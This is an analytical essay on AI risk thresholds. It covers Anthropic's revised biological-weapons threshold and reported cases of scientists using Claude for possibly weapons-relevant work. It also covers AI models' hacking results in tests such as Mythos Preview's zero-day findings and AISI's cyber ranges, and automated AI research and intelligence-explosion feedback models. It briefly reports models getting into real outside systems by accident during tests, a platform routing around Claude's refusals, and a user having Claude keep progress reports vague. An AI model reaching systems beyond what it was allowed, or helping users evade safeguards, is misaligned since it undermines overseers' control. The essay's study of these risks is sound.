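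The new wording implies that the bottleneck is access to people. If a few hundred specialists could already lead such a project, most of the necessary knowledge must exist, and the danger doesn't depend on anyone discovering a missing principle. But hardly any group can recruit one of these specialists. A model would cross the threshold by doing what they can already do. That includes having good ideas, so discovery still matters under the new wording, as one of the specialists' skills.

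The change also raised the amount of help a model must be able to give to cross the threshold. In February, Anthropic recommended strict protections for any model that could "significantly help" a team make such a weapon. A model now has to be able to stand in for the expert. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That seems to be significant help, at least if the weapon were destructive enough for the February definition. But it falls short of replacing the expert, so a model can make a novel weapon more likely without crossing the new threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but said this was a much less clear judgement than for earlier models.

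Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that, despite its verdict, the company launched Fable 5, the public version of the same model, with almost all questions about biology blocked. It cites an assessment by American intelligence agencies that several states probably still have offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic thought that if a sophisticated state of this kind made a determined attempt, it could have a significant chance of getting round the safeguards altogether by reaching the unprotected model, for instance by stealing it.

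Outside critics mostly agree with the verdicts on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 but think they are poorly justified. Mowshowitz says that nobody knows what result would have crossed the threshold, and that the final decision comes down to "vibes". This criticism seems fair, because Mythos 5.1 reached the stated pass marks on several automatic tasks without changing the outcome, and the judgements that did decide it have no stated pass mark.

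Other reviewers object that these judgements come from very few people. Only three chemists rated Mythos 5.1, for example, and they disagreed widely. Outside organisations examined an early copy of the model for some other risks, but Anthropic mentions no independent assessment of the biological and chemical evidence. The reviewers also think the RNA task may underestimate the model, because it could use only about $50 worth of text, while a human expert could earn several times that in the same few hours.

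gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* argues that gaps in the measurements create a bias towards concluding that a model is safe. If a company has to find positive evidence that a model has crossed a line, poor tests will tend to leave it on the near side. The article suggests intermediate warning levels as a remedy. Anthropic has something like this in practice, since it put wider restrictions on Mythos 5 and 5.1 than on weaker models without saying that either had crossed CB-2. But a voluntary precaution is easier to withdraw than one that a written rule requires.

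### Five research programmes that used Claude

Anthropic chose the participants and tasks in all these tests. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases outside such tests in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic believed it was the first company to publish such evidence. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

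Two of the cases involved making viruses more dangerous or better adapted to mammals, which some scientists do openly to prepare for natural outbreaks. In one, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application, and investigators found that the work was planned for a military institute. The request would normally have gone through a platform that gave dozens of biologists hidden access to American models. The platform's developers later used other companies' models for questions that Claude would refuse. In the other case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters limited the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company thinks these models helped mainly with routine analysis and planning.

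Claude contributed more in a third case, on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. A user had Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters allowed this, partly because the proposal was about weakening a virus. Writing the hypothesis for a plausible grant is more than clerical work, but Kuhn would still call it normal science.

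The last two researchers worked on toxins and venoms, and both described their aims largely as medical. One built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for generating improved versions. The other redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to be vague in progress reports about which toxins they were. The work was largely unhindered because Anthropic had built its filters to stop novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were experts designing new molecules.

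Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and every project it describes could have had a medical or protective purpose. Some press coverage went further than this evidence. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says the scientists used the models "to develop biological weapons". In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the findings before their release, calls them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI.

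That doesn't settle what the programmes are for. Most scientists in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them otherwise. Secrecy about a toxin's identity is suspicious, but a scientist in a country where Anthropic does not offer its services also has an innocent reason for secrecy. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

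The cases are also weak evidence about uplift, because Anthropic could not compare the scientists' progress with what they would have achieved without Claude, and none of the scientists used the Mythos or Fable models. Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that states are interested in using AI for such research, not as a sign that an attack is near.

Still, the cases fit the new wording of CB-2 better than the discovery requirement. The scientists already had laboratories, training and their own research questions. They used AI to analyse data, write applications and generate variants of known molecules, and almost all of this is adaptation. If one of these programmes produced a new weapon, it would be hard to identify a discovery that the AI had made.

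Filters based on known weapons are poorly suited to this kind of work, because the same request can come from someone developing a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only by checking who the users are. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, adds that the company acted voluntarily and that there are no legal guardrails. The platform from the first case returned within days of losing its accounts.

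## Cyberattacks with known and new techniques

A cyberattack doesn't require a laboratory or manual skill, so the physical barriers that stopped novices in biology don't apply. A language model can carry out every step, from studying the target to running the attack. This makes computer security a good field for studying how much damage known techniques can do and when an attacker needs new ones.

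### Old flaws, new flaws and new kinds of attack

Attacks that use a published flaw take little originality. When a software company learns of a flaw, it usually releases a fix, or patch, and announces what the patch repairs. Anyone who hasn't installed it is then open to an attack that somebody may already have written. Using a stolen password takes even less ingenuity, because the attacker only has to log in.

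A zero-day is a flaw that defenders do not yet know about, so no fix exists. Nearly all zero-days are new instances of mistakes that programmers have made for decades. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program copies more data into a space than the space can hold, and the excess overwrites something important. A worm that crippled much of the early internet in 1988 exploited a buffer overflow. Somebody who finds one today has used an old method to learn a new fact about one program.

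New classes of attack are much rarer. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, which exploits how processors save time by predicting what a program will do next. A wrong prediction leaves traces that can reveal secret data. Spectre affected most processors then in use, yet no large attack is publicly known to have used it, presumably because criminals had easier methods.

| Kind of attack | What is new | Step on the four-step scale |
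|---|---|---|
| Stolen password, or a published attack on a published flaw | Nothing | Retrieval |
| Attack worked out from a published patch | The attack code | Adaptation |
| Zero-day of a familiar kind | The knowledge that this program has the flaw | Adaptation |
| Several flaws joined to get past several defences | The way the flaws fit together | Adaptation or new combination |
| New class of attack | A way of failing that nobody had considered | New combination or new principle |

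Even Spectre may belong on the third step rather than the fourth, because researchers had been recovering secrets from the timing of computations since the 1990s.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

In May 2017, a program called WannaCry encrypted the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. Hospitals in England had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. WannaCry spread by itself through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched in March. America's National Security Agency had found the flaw years before and kept it secret, but reportedly warned Microsoft in time for the patch. In April, an unidentified group published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. WannaCry's creators, whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea, used that tool and did not need to discover a flaw themselves.

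NotPetya followed in June. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread partly through the same flaw. It also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to reach patched machines on the same network. The White House put the damage at $10 billion. That is ten times the $1 billion threshold in OpenAI's legal document of May 2026, but far below the hundreds of billions in its main definition of severe harm.

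The best example of an attack that relied on new flaws is Stuxnet, discovered in 2010. It damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at a closed Iranian nuclear plant, and its makers used four zero-days to get it there unnoticed. New flaws are much more useful to an attacker who wants one well-guarded target than to one who will take any victim.

### How intruders get in

The 2026 edition of a yearly study of data breaches by Verizon, an American telecoms company, covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that intruders got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, while the share that began with stolen or misused passwords fell from 22% to 13%. Organisations had fixed only 26% of the critical flaws that were already public.

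The fall in password abuse is partly due to a change in method, as Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) points out. The 13% also covers only breaches in which password abuse was the first step. Passwork, a company that sells password software, notes that passwords played a part at some stage in 39% of breaches.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found a similar pattern in the intrusions it investigated in 2025 (*M-Trends 2026*, 2026). Where it could tell how the attackers got in, they exploited a flaw in 32% of cases, tricked somebody by phone in 11% and used stolen passwords in 9%.

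The 32% includes attacks on both known flaws and zero-days, because Mandiant counts them in the same category. The three flaws it saw attackers exploit most often all started as zero-days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that exploitation began, on average, about a week before the patch came out. Zero-days therefore matter a good deal to serious criminals and spies.

Still, the three flaws were of familiar types. In two, the software did not properly check who was making a request, and in the third it trusted data from an unknown source. Other attackers also copied the first ones. At least four groups exploited one of the flaws, in SAP business software, before the patch, and Mandiant's colleagues tracked six more doing so afterwards. Even if every exploit in Mandiant's count had been a zero-day, about two thirds of the intrusions would have begun some other way.

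These figures predate the strongest AI attackers. Verizon (2026) says its data come from before the latest models, and Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

### The flaws Claude Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but initially restricted it to selected companies and developers because of its skill at attacking software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe their tests of the model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They gave it a program and its source code on an isolated computer, with a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code for possible flaws, ran the program to check them, and wrote a report with a demonstration. Many copies worked on different files at once, starting with those the model had rated most promising.

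Carlini and colleagues preferred zero-days, flaws that nobody yet knew about, to published flaws because a model can't have memorised them. Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws that it rated as serious. Human specialists checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

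The OpenBSD flaw shows how a zero-day can combine known mistakes with a new discovery. The code checked only one end of a range of numbers and mishandled very large numbers. Both kinds of mistake have been in textbooks for decades, but the model noticed that together they made a seemingly impossible condition true, which every human reviewer since 1998 had missed.

Turning a flaw into a working break-in is a separate skill, and here the improvement was larger. On one set of flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. When Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 published flaws in Linux, it selected 40 as potentially usable, and more than half of its attempts to build attacks on them succeeded. In other tests it combined up to four flaws to get past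 Linux's defences.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later said in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability to recombine pieces into complete attacks had concerned them most.

The model also helped novices. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to work overnight on a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete, working attack the next morning. This evidence is anecdotal and lacks the control group that made the Active Site trial so informative, but no participant in that trial could hand the whole task to a model. Even after several thousand scans of Linux, however, the model could not break in from outside, because the system's layers of defence stopped it.

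### From a weak network to a hardened one

Finding flaws in one program is easier than taking over a company's network, where an intruder has to move through many machines. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to test whether models can take over a network. In April, it tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a range that simulates the network of a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimated that the 32-step attack would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all attempts. No model had completed it before. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

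Success on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, is harder to dismiss as puzzle-solving than success on The Last Ones, where AISI had planted the weaknesses. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy with a security firm and did not deliberately include a way in. The models started on a machine connected to the network, without any passwords, and had to gain control of the Windows computers in the research division. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

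Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12. But all 12 runs were against the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do against a different one.

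AISI credits the models with original security research, by which it means that they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, adds that they devised new techniques for the obstacles they met, drawing on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen models behave this way in its earlier ranges. Skilled human testers do the same when standard tools fail. On the four-step scale, this looks like adaptation with some new combinations, and nothing described amounts to a new class of attack.

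The test differed from a real attack in several ways, and not all of them made it easier.

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off | Easier than an attack through the public product |
| Protective software was running, but no person or AI responded to alarms | Easier |
| A router error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones | Easier than AISI intended, though real networks contain such errors too |
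| A Windows feature that protects passwords was off | Easier |
| The network was small and tidy, with no cloud services or real users | Uncertain: fewer defences, but also no forgotten accounts or gullible staff |
| No human helped the models | Harder |

The lack of active defenders is probably the most important condition, but it may matter less than it seems. In Mandiant's investigations, intruders had typically been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed them, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than one day. But a well-staffed bank or defence ministry would notice intruders sooner than the typical victim, and an AI that tries everything sets off more alarms than a patient human spy.

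### How AI attacks real systems

Results from tests on real products are more mixed than Zero Energy's. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra challenges involving real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, but none in the top "elite" category.

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real outside systems by accident during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them used basic methods such as trying exposed passwords. Even a model that can do original research does not need a new technique to enter a system whose password is exposed.

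By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was reporting a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models or resold access to closed ones. Their agents search thoroughly, learn quickly from failures and cost little to run, but they are noisy and so far easy to detect. The agency thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen.

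The NCSC knows only about attacks that someone notices and reports, so it could be missing clever ones that use new techniques. But the reported attacks are enough to show that AI can cause real harm with old techniques.

### Whether danger waited for original work

AI was already a danger to poorly defended targets before AISI had seen any model do original research in its cyber ranges. Criminals were using it to exploit known weaknesses, and models weaker than the Astras are good enough for such attacks.

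Against hardened targets, however, danger and originality appeared together. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy every time, and only the models that did research along the way succeeded. Those models are also better at most other things, so originality may not have made the difference. How much novelty an attacker needs seems to depend on how good the defences are. OpenAI takes a similar view in defining its Critical level for cyberattack, which a model reaches either by finding and exploiting zero-days in many hardened systems or by carrying out novel strategies against hardened targets. Only the second route clearly requires more than exploiting familiar kinds of flaw.

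Novel discovery works better as a sign of dangerous capability here than in biology. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to attack software, and that AISI regards such skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress. A model that succeeds at research may well be good at hacking too. But that success is a poor warning because it can come after the danger. Mythos Preview was finding zero-days in every major operating system six months before OpenAI published its mathematical results.

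Success in a simulation still falls far short of catastrophe. In Zero Energy, the models only had to recover one administrator's password data, and they did no damage with it. In December 2015, hackers who had broken into three Ukrainian power companies with deceptive emails and stolen passwords cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers. Engineers restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and switching it back on by hand.

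Cheap AI could increase the number of attacks more than their severity. At $168 a run, 10,000 attempts would cost $1.68 million. If 1% succeeded against real companies, the attackers would control 100 networks at once, which could easily do more financial damage than NotPetya. The 1% is a guess, and real networks would probably cost more to attack. To kill thousands of people, the attackers would also have to understand particular power grids, water plants or hospitals well enough to cause harm that engineers couldn't quickly undo. Stuxnet's makers prepared for years to cause such harm at a single plant.

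## Whether AI can improve AI without new ideas

Even if a catastrophe requires genuine discovery, a model that never discovers anything could contribute to one by helping people build a better model that does. The discovery requirement is therefore lasting reassurance only if AI research itself depends on discoveries that AI can't make. Some AI engineers believe something close to this. They say a good programmer can already implement a clearly described idea within hours, and that research is slow because good ideas are rare and large experiments are expensive.

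### Five kinds of work

AI research automation, the use of AI systems to design, test and train better AI systems, covers several activities. For example, a researcher might suspect that a language model would learn faster if it were trained on easier texts first.

| Kind of work | In this example |
|---|---|
| Proposing ideas | Thinking of the order of the texts as something to change |
| Choosing among ideas | Deciding to test this before forty other suggestions |
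| Writing code | Making a program that scores texts for difficulty and sorts them |
| Running experiments | Training one small model on sorted texts and another on shuffled ones, and restarting them when machines fail |
| Interpreting results | Judging whether a 1% difference is real and would persist in a much larger model |

An AI with no originality could write the code and run the experiments. Suppose proposing ideas takes 20% of research time and people keep doing it at the same speed, while AI makes everything else ten times faster. Work that used to take 100 days would then take 28, with 20 for the ideas and 8 for the rest, so research would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the rest took no time, the ideas would still take 20 days, so research could go at most 5 times as fast.

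Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the point about parallel computing in 1967. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* uses the law to object to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which automated research soon leads to superhuman AI.

The law is a good objection to enormous speed-ups, but it allows fairly large ones. In the example, ten years of research take less than three even though AI contributes no ideas. The speed-up is much smaller if AI also lacks judgement. If choosing and interpreting take up another 30% of the time and also stay at human speed, a tenfold gain on the remaining half makes research only 1.8 times as fast, and the maximum possible speed-up falls to twofold. Poor judgement, which models also show in other open-ended work, could hold back automated research more than a lack of ideas.

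The calculation also assumes that people will keep dividing their work in the same proportions, which they probably won't. Once writing code and running small experiments takes little effort, a researcher can test thirty mediocre ideas instead of spending a week looking for a good one.

### What eight times as much code implies

Some evidence suggests that researchers do adjust in this way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

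Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold rise in the amount of code could mean for research as a whole. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, such as thinking and discussion. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of code, because researchers could at most double the time they spend on the other work. Since the amount rose eightfold, the other work can't be such a strict bottleneck.

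Kwa then uses a standard economic formula in which code and other work can partly replace each other. If code output rises by a factor M, and coding used to take a share β of the time, researchers get M^β times as much done. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, that is 2.83 times as much. His central estimate is lower, about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. He counts no gain outside coding.

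The estimate is fragile, and Kwa says that colleagues at METR disagree with it. AI may write longer code to do the same thing. In METR's trial with open-source developers in early 2025, the AI-assisted code was perhaps 1.8 times as long, and correcting for that would bring his estimate down to about 2. People may also use AI to write programs they would not have written by hand, such as a web page for monitoring a long experiment. Researchers' own estimates of how much faster they have become are also unreliable. The developers in the same trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower.

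### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from measuring the models that the research produces rather than the research work itself. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic has about doubled its pace on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

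METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the explanation isn't faster growth in training compute, the amount of computing used to train models. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

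Outsiders can't check the most important parts of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps to build a better one.) METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic had reasons to appear both fast and careful. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, while its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down, as Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating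 AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The public figures are also consistent with a smaller effect. Other ways of analysing the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The shape of the curve is debatable too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the scores and found that they fit quite well with a jump when the first Mythos model arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. The jump could have a one-off cause, since *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested earlier in the year that Mythos Preview might belong to a new, larger class of models. In that case, progress could slow again. The same essay asks whether Anthropic tunes its models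 to its internal benchmarks, and mentions technology writer Ramez Naam's attempt to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public scale. These doubts are reasonable, but even in dprkay's version, progress is faster after the jump than before it.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI is doubling the pace of progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as productive, because researchers are only one of the inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

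Better models come from more training compute and from better methods, which get more out of the same compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total pace of progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

Finding better methods takes researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of improvement rises only with the square root of the work, so researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from their internal models.

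This arithmetic depends heavily on its assumptions. Kwa cites a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that gives researchers' work slightly more weight and doesn't separate out training compute. Under that formula, researchers need to be only 3.5 times as fast to double the pace. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that AI was already as useful as having all of Anthropic's technical staff work four times as fast at everything.

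Cotra's figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI helps only with routine work. By Amdahl's law, researchers can be ten times as fast only if the work that AI doesn't speed up took no more than a tenth of their time. If the figure is right, either proposing, choosing and interpreting never took much time, or AI now helps with them too. A 3.5-fold speed-up could come from coding and experiments alone, as long as the rest took no more than about 29% of the time. The size of the speed-up is therefore evidence about whether AI is contributing ideas, but the estimates vary too widely to settle the question.

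### Evidence from OpenAI and Jared Kaplan

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

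The agents usually fail at writing code to serve models, even though it is engineering with a clear purpose, so whether a task is routine or creative doesn't explain the difference. Some of the improvement since March may also come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents.

Researchers at OpenAI evidently find the agents useful anyway. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. But OpenAI describes people as still central to AI development. A different test by METR had a similar result. Its staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

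Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of training compute have usually been too high, and he attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better methods. This fits METR's conclusion that extra training compute does not explain the acceleration.

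But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a company uses compute for thousands of experiments as well as for the final training run. A method that reduces the compute needed for the final run may have taken a great deal of compute to find. That matters for automation because a company can copy an AI researcher many times much more easily than it can give each copy a data centre.

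### Small refinements and large inventions

Whether AI can find better methods without new principles depends on where better methods have come from. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues used results from more than 200 language models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, accounted for only about two years of this progress. Most of the rest presumably came from a long series of improvements to data, training and design, the kind of work a tireless but unoriginal researcher might do well.

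Hans Gundlach and colleagues came to a very different conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimate, based on the work of Ho and colleagues, that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, they removed well-known improvements from small models and measured how much worse the models became. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. Others described in the literature added less than another factor of 10, so together they explained less than a factor of 100.

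Scale explained most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design, with different amounts of compute, and found that the transformer's advantage grows as compute increases. Including this effect, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain. At the scale of the largest models of 2023, about 91% of the gain came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, taken together.

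This is the best evidence for the sceptic, because it suggests that many small refinements added up to rather little. It covers only the years up to 2023 and relies on extrapolating from small models to large ones. Still, measuring each improvement separately seems a better way to estimate its contribution than fitting a smooth trend to published results, as Ho and colleagues did.

But neither of the two large changes was obviously a new principle. The transformer, introduced in a 2017 paper, was built around attention, a technique that lets a model look back at the relevant words. Other researchers had added attention to translation systems in 2014. The transformer kept attention and dropped the older machinery that read a sentence one word at a time. On the four-step scale of novelty, this looks like a new combination, made partly by removing something.

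Finding a better balance between model size and training text took even less originality. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for how large a model should be for a given amount of compute. Researchers at DeepMind checked the rule in 2022 by training more than 400 models of different sizes, and found that developers had been making their models much too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The correction, known as Chinchilla after the model they built with it, came from careful measurement, so an AI that could only design and run experiments might well have found it.

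The two changes do require judgement about scale. In 2017, nobody could have seen the transformer's full advantage in a small experiment, because the advantage was small at that scale. Somebody had to commit expensive computing to it without knowing how well it would work. An AI that tested thousands of ideas in small experiments could find the next such design and discard it as a minor improvement.

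More recent progress doesn't settle the question. One important cause has been reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. The technique is decades old, but using it to train language models to reason was new. Anthropic's pace may have doubled without any large invention, but outsiders wouldn't know if there had been one, because Anthropic removed information that might help competitors.

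### When improvement feeds on itself

A constant speed-up is different from progress that keeps getting faster. Researchers usually study the difference with a feedback model, which Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has helped develop. In this model, more research makes AI software better, and better software does more research. But each improvement takes more research than the last, because the easier ones have already been made.

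Researchers summarise the balance with a number r, the returns to research. Each time the total research done so far doubles, the quality of the software doubles r times. If AI does all the research, compute stays fixed, and software twice as good does research twice as fast, then each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the research goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

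If r is above 1, that factor is below 1, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (software about 1,000 times better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
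| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 1 month | 2.4 years |

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho put r at about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 for automated AI research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Even if r is above 1 now, it can't stay there forever, because software must eventually approach some physical limit.

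Limited compute makes the condition harder to meet. If research speed rises only with the square root of the researchers' work, as in Cotra's calculation, software twice as good does research only 1.41 times as fast. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 2, so an r of 1.4 is not enough. This correction may be too strict, because better software also lets each experiment use less compute, so the same computers can run more of them. Still, people who agree about r can disagree about whether progress will accelerate if they disagree about how much compute limits research.

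Gundlach's result is another reason for doubt. If the best new methods are valuable only with more compute, research on a fixed amount of compute will miss much of what made past progress fast.

Naam made a broader argument against runaway progress in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014). He pointed out that Intel already used tens of thousands of people and a vast number of processors to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. Together, the people and processors formed a system much more intelligent than any person, and it was working to improve itself. Yet progress stayed steady for decades, with each doubling taking about as long as the last.

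Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up even that steady pace of improvement in chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Naam's comparison is a useful warning against assuming that any feedback loop must lead to explosive growth. It is weaker as a forecast, because Intel's loop depended on human engineers, who didn't think faster when the chips improved, and on factories that took years to build, whereas AI software could improve without either.

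### Shorter timelines or an intelligence explosion

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's assessment as strong evidence about how soon AI will automate AI research, but only moderate evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will follow. An intelligence explosion usually means that progress accelerates until AI is far beyond human ability.

He divides the feedback loop into three links. The link from better models to more research work looks much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in ECI has greatly increased useful work. The link from more work to faster research also looks stronger. If compute were a strict bottleneck, as some economists have suggested, extra work would have made little difference, yet progress roughly doubled. But compute could still become a bottleneck somewhat later, which he always considered more likely. He learned only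 a little about the last link, from faster research to better models. He concludes that it could still go either way.

The AI Futures Project drew stronger conclusions from the same report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. (This is about 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, since 2^0.8 = 1.74.) In August, even their most aggressive model had given this speedup less than a 4% chance by November. They all now expect that, barring a deliberate slowdown, at some point in 2027 a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones.

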